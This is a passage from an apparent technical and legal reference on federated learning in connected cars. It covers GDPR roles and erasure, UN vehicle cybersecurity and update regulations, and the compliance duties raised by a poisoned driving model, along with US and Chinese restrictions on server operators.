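The GDPR assigns duties according to what each organisation does. A controller decides the purpose and the essential means, and a processor handles data on a controller's instructions. The EDPB says that the parties should settle these roles before processing begins. For a shared training system, the likely roles are:

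| Arrangement | Likely roles |
|---|---|
| A road authority runs the edge server on the carmaker's instructions | The carmaker is the controller and the authority is its processor |
| The carmaker and the authority design the training together, for driving and for traffic management | Joint controllers |
| A mobile operator only carries encrypted messages | Neither role for the training, though telecoms privacy rules apply |
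| The authority trains a model by itself and the carmaker later installs it | Separate controllers, each responsible for its own processing |

Joint controllers must agree on how to divide their responsibilities, but a driver can exercise GDPR rights against any of them. If a carmaker uses a model that an authority trained, and the model still contains personal data, the carmaker should check that the training was lawful.

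Splitting trust between servers complicates this. In the four-server protocol by Del Pozzo and colleagues, no single operator can read an update, so none can show a driver what the car sent. The GDPR does not require a controller to collect extra information just to identify someone, but a driver can supply it. The signed upload receipt recommended earlier as evidence against a dishonest server could also help identify the driver.

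### What could erasure mean?

Drivers can ask a controller to erase their data if, for example, they withdraw consent and no other legal ground applies. It is simple to delete recordings in the car and updates stored on the server, but difficult to remove an update's effect on the shared model.

In the first example in this reference, vehicles A, B and C moved a parameter from 1.0 to 1.06. Without C, the weighted average update would have been (100 × 0.6 + 300 × 0.2) / 400 = 0.3, giving a value of 1.30. A server that kept all three updates could remove C's contribution immediately by recalculating the average. It could no longer do this after another round, because A and B would have trained from 1.06, so their new updates would also depend on C's data.

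An exact correction requires retraining from the round before C joined. A data centre can do this if it still has the dataset, but a fleet could do it only if the other cars had kept their old recordings and took part again. Keeping every update would make corrections easier, but it would also give an attacker more to steal. Secure aggregation prevents the server from keeping individual updates.

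An anonymous model contains no personal data to erase. If a model is not anonymous and was trained unlawfully, the EDPB says regulators can order the company to erase part of the dataset, all of it, or the model itself. Regulators should consider whether the order is proportionate, including the risk to people and the technical and financial feasibility, and may consider whether the company can retrain the model. The EDPB's opinion also mentions unlearning, techniques for removing the influence of particular data without full retraining, but does not specify how complete the removal must be.

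### Vehicle cybersecurity duties

UN Regulation 155 requires a carmaker to run a cybersecurity management system, meaning documented processes for finding, reducing and monitoring risks throughout a vehicle's life. UN Regulation 156 requires a similar system for software updates. The EU applied both to new vehicle types from July 2022 and to all new vehicles from July 2024. ISO/SAE 21434, an industry standard rather than a law, sets out engineering methods that a carmaker can use to meet Regulation 155. This account follows the three texts as published in 2021, and later amendments may have changed some details.

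Regulation 155 places its duties on the carmaker, even when someone else runs the edge server. The carmaker must assess the car's interactions with outside systems and manage risks from suppliers and service providers. A road authority that runs roadside units may have separate duties under NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive for essential services.

Flaws in suppliers' software can put a carmaker's compliance at risk. *Security Analysis of LTE Connectivity in Connected Cars* (2025), a case study of Tesla, found that attacks on the mobile connection can silently undermine the secure delivery of updates, which raises concerns about compliance with both UN regulations. Tesla responded that many of the weaknesses came from Qualcomm and Quectel modem software, which other carmakers also use.

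### A poisoned model reaches the fleet

Suppose attackers with registered cars train on false labels, and the resulting model often reads water as dry road, as in the simulation described earlier. The carmaker installs it across the fleet. An investigator could then ask for the following:

| Rule | What the carmaker should have assessed | What it should have tested | What it should have recorded |
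|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation 155 | Threats to the vehicle type, including those from edge servers and other cars | Whether its security measures work | The risk assessment, test results and findings from monitoring |
| Regulation 156 | Whether the new model affects a type-approved system, such as emergency braking | Whether the update works correctly and safely | Versions before and after, the target vehicles, the update's purpose and proof that it passed |
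| ISO/SAE 21434 | The possible harm, the ways to cause it and how feasible each one is | Whether the design meets its security goals | The reasons for each decision about risk |

An annex to Regulation 155 lists threats that every carmaker must consider, including compromised servers, misuse of the update process and Sybil attacks. The list does not appear to include poisoned training data, but carmakers must also consider any other relevant risk. Researchers have published many poisoning attacks, so a carmaker would struggle to argue that the risk was unforeseeable.

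Under ISO/SAE 21434, the analysis would start by identifying what needs protection, in this case the integrity of the shared model. A corrupted model could make a car brake too late on a wet road, so the safety impact could be severe. An attacker might corrupt it by parking six cars that train on falsely labeled data beside a quiet roadside unit. Engineers would rate how feasible this attack is and combine that rating with the impact to get a risk value from 1 to 5. They could then avoid the risk by not training at that unit, reduce it with filters and tests, share it through contracts or insurance, or accept it and record why.

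After the attack, Regulation 155 requires the carmaker to respond and to check whether its protections still work. The carmaker must also report its monitoring results to the approval authority at least once a year. Regulation 156 requires a car to return to its previous software, or enter a safe state, when a wireless update fails or is interrupted. This provision would not help here, because a poisoned model installs without error even though it makes dangerous mistakes. The carmaker would need its own way to withdraw such a model.

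The GDPR would probably matter less because it requires security for personal data, and a model can misread wet roads without exposing anyone's information.

### Does retraining count as a software update?

Regulation 156 defines a software update as a package that upgrades software to a new version, including a change to its configuration parameters. Software includes digital data as well as instructions, so new model parameters that a car downloads and uses for driving fit this definition. If the update affects a type-approved system, the carmaker has to assess whether the approval still holds and may need to have it extended.

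Two other cases are less clear:

- A car downloads the shared model only to train it, and drives with a different, approved model. Its driving does not change, so the copy is probably not an update in the sense that matters for type approval.
- A car retrains its own driving model and uses the result without downloading anything. No package arrives, so the definition fits poorly, but the car's behaviour may change just as much.

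No approval authority appears to have published a ruling on either case. The safest design keeps training separate from release. A roadside unit that finished a round every minute would produce 1,440 versions a day, and nobody could validate and document each one for use on the road. The carmaker could instead train continuously, select one version every few months, test it and send it out as an ordinary software update. The whole fleet would then have one identifiable version, whereas a car's software could change several times on one journey if every junction supplied its own driving model.

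### Duties without numbers

These rules tell a company what to achieve but leave most of the technical limits to its judgement:

| Duty | Standard in the rule | Number the company has to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Make a model anonymous | The likelihood of extraction is "insignificant" | The privacy budget and the acceptable success rate of attacks |
| Protect personal data under the GDPR | Security is "appropriate" to the risk | The minimum number of cars in a sum and how many may collude |
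| Test security under Regulation 155 | Testing is "appropriate and sufficient" | The share of hostile cars in the test |
| Respond to threats under Regulation 155 | Within a "reasonable timeframe" | How quickly to withdraw a harmful model |
| Validate an update under Regulation 156 | The update passes the carmaker's checks | The permitted rise in a dangerous error |

The EDPB names differential privacy as a technique that regulators should look for, but it sets no privacy budget. A carmaker that chooses a budget must therefore justify it and state whether it covers one image, one upload or everything a car sends.

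### US and Chinese limits on who may run the server

The United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR. EPIC's *On the Road to Risk* (October 2026) says recent state laws and federal enforcement have begun to address connected cars but leave major gaps. National-security rules are more likely than privacy rules to determine who can run an edge server.

The Commerce Department issued its Connected Vehicle Rule in January 2025. According to slides from the Privacy Security Academy (May 2026), the rule restricts the import and sale of connected vehicles that contain certain software or hardware from companies under Chinese or Russian ownership, control or direction. Carmakers and importers must declare compliance at least 60 days before the first sale or import. As issued, the rule applied to software from model year 2027 and to communications hardware from model year 2030.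 Quectel, one of the modem suppliers Tesla named, is Chinese.

The rule covers car components, not roadside servers. But if a Chinese-controlled company ran the server that trained an automated-driving model, the model could count as software developed by that company. The rule does not mention federated learning, so a carmaker would be taking a legal risk by assuming that the model does not count.

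A Justice Department rule that took effect in April 2025 limits how much access companies linked to China, Russia and four other countries can have to bulk sensitive data about Americans. The threshold for precise location data is 1,000 devices, and the rule applies even if the data are encrypted or pseudonymised. A busy roadside unit could pass that threshold in a day if it logged which cars it served. Whether model updates count as location data is unclear, but the server's connection records might.

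China's trial provisions on automotive data, which took effect in October 2021, likewise favour processing data inside the car. Their definition of "important data" includes images from outside the car that show faces or number plates, traffic flows in sensitive areas and personal information about more than 100,000 people. Companies must store important data in China and pass a security assessment before sending it abroad. A 2022 notice from the natural resources ministry treats the collection of coordinates, images and laser scans by connected cars as surveying, which requires a licence. A foreign carmaker would typically have to hire a licensed Chinese company for that work.

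China also has national standards for vehicle cybersecurity (GB 44495) and software updates (GB 44496), which applied to new vehicle types from January 2026. Later guidance may have changed the details of the older data rules.

A carmaker that sells in both China and the United States would probably need a separate server operator in each country. It could still try to merge the models, but it would first have to determine whether a model trained on Chinese roads contains important data, and whether a model that a Chinese company helped train can be used in cars sold in the United States.
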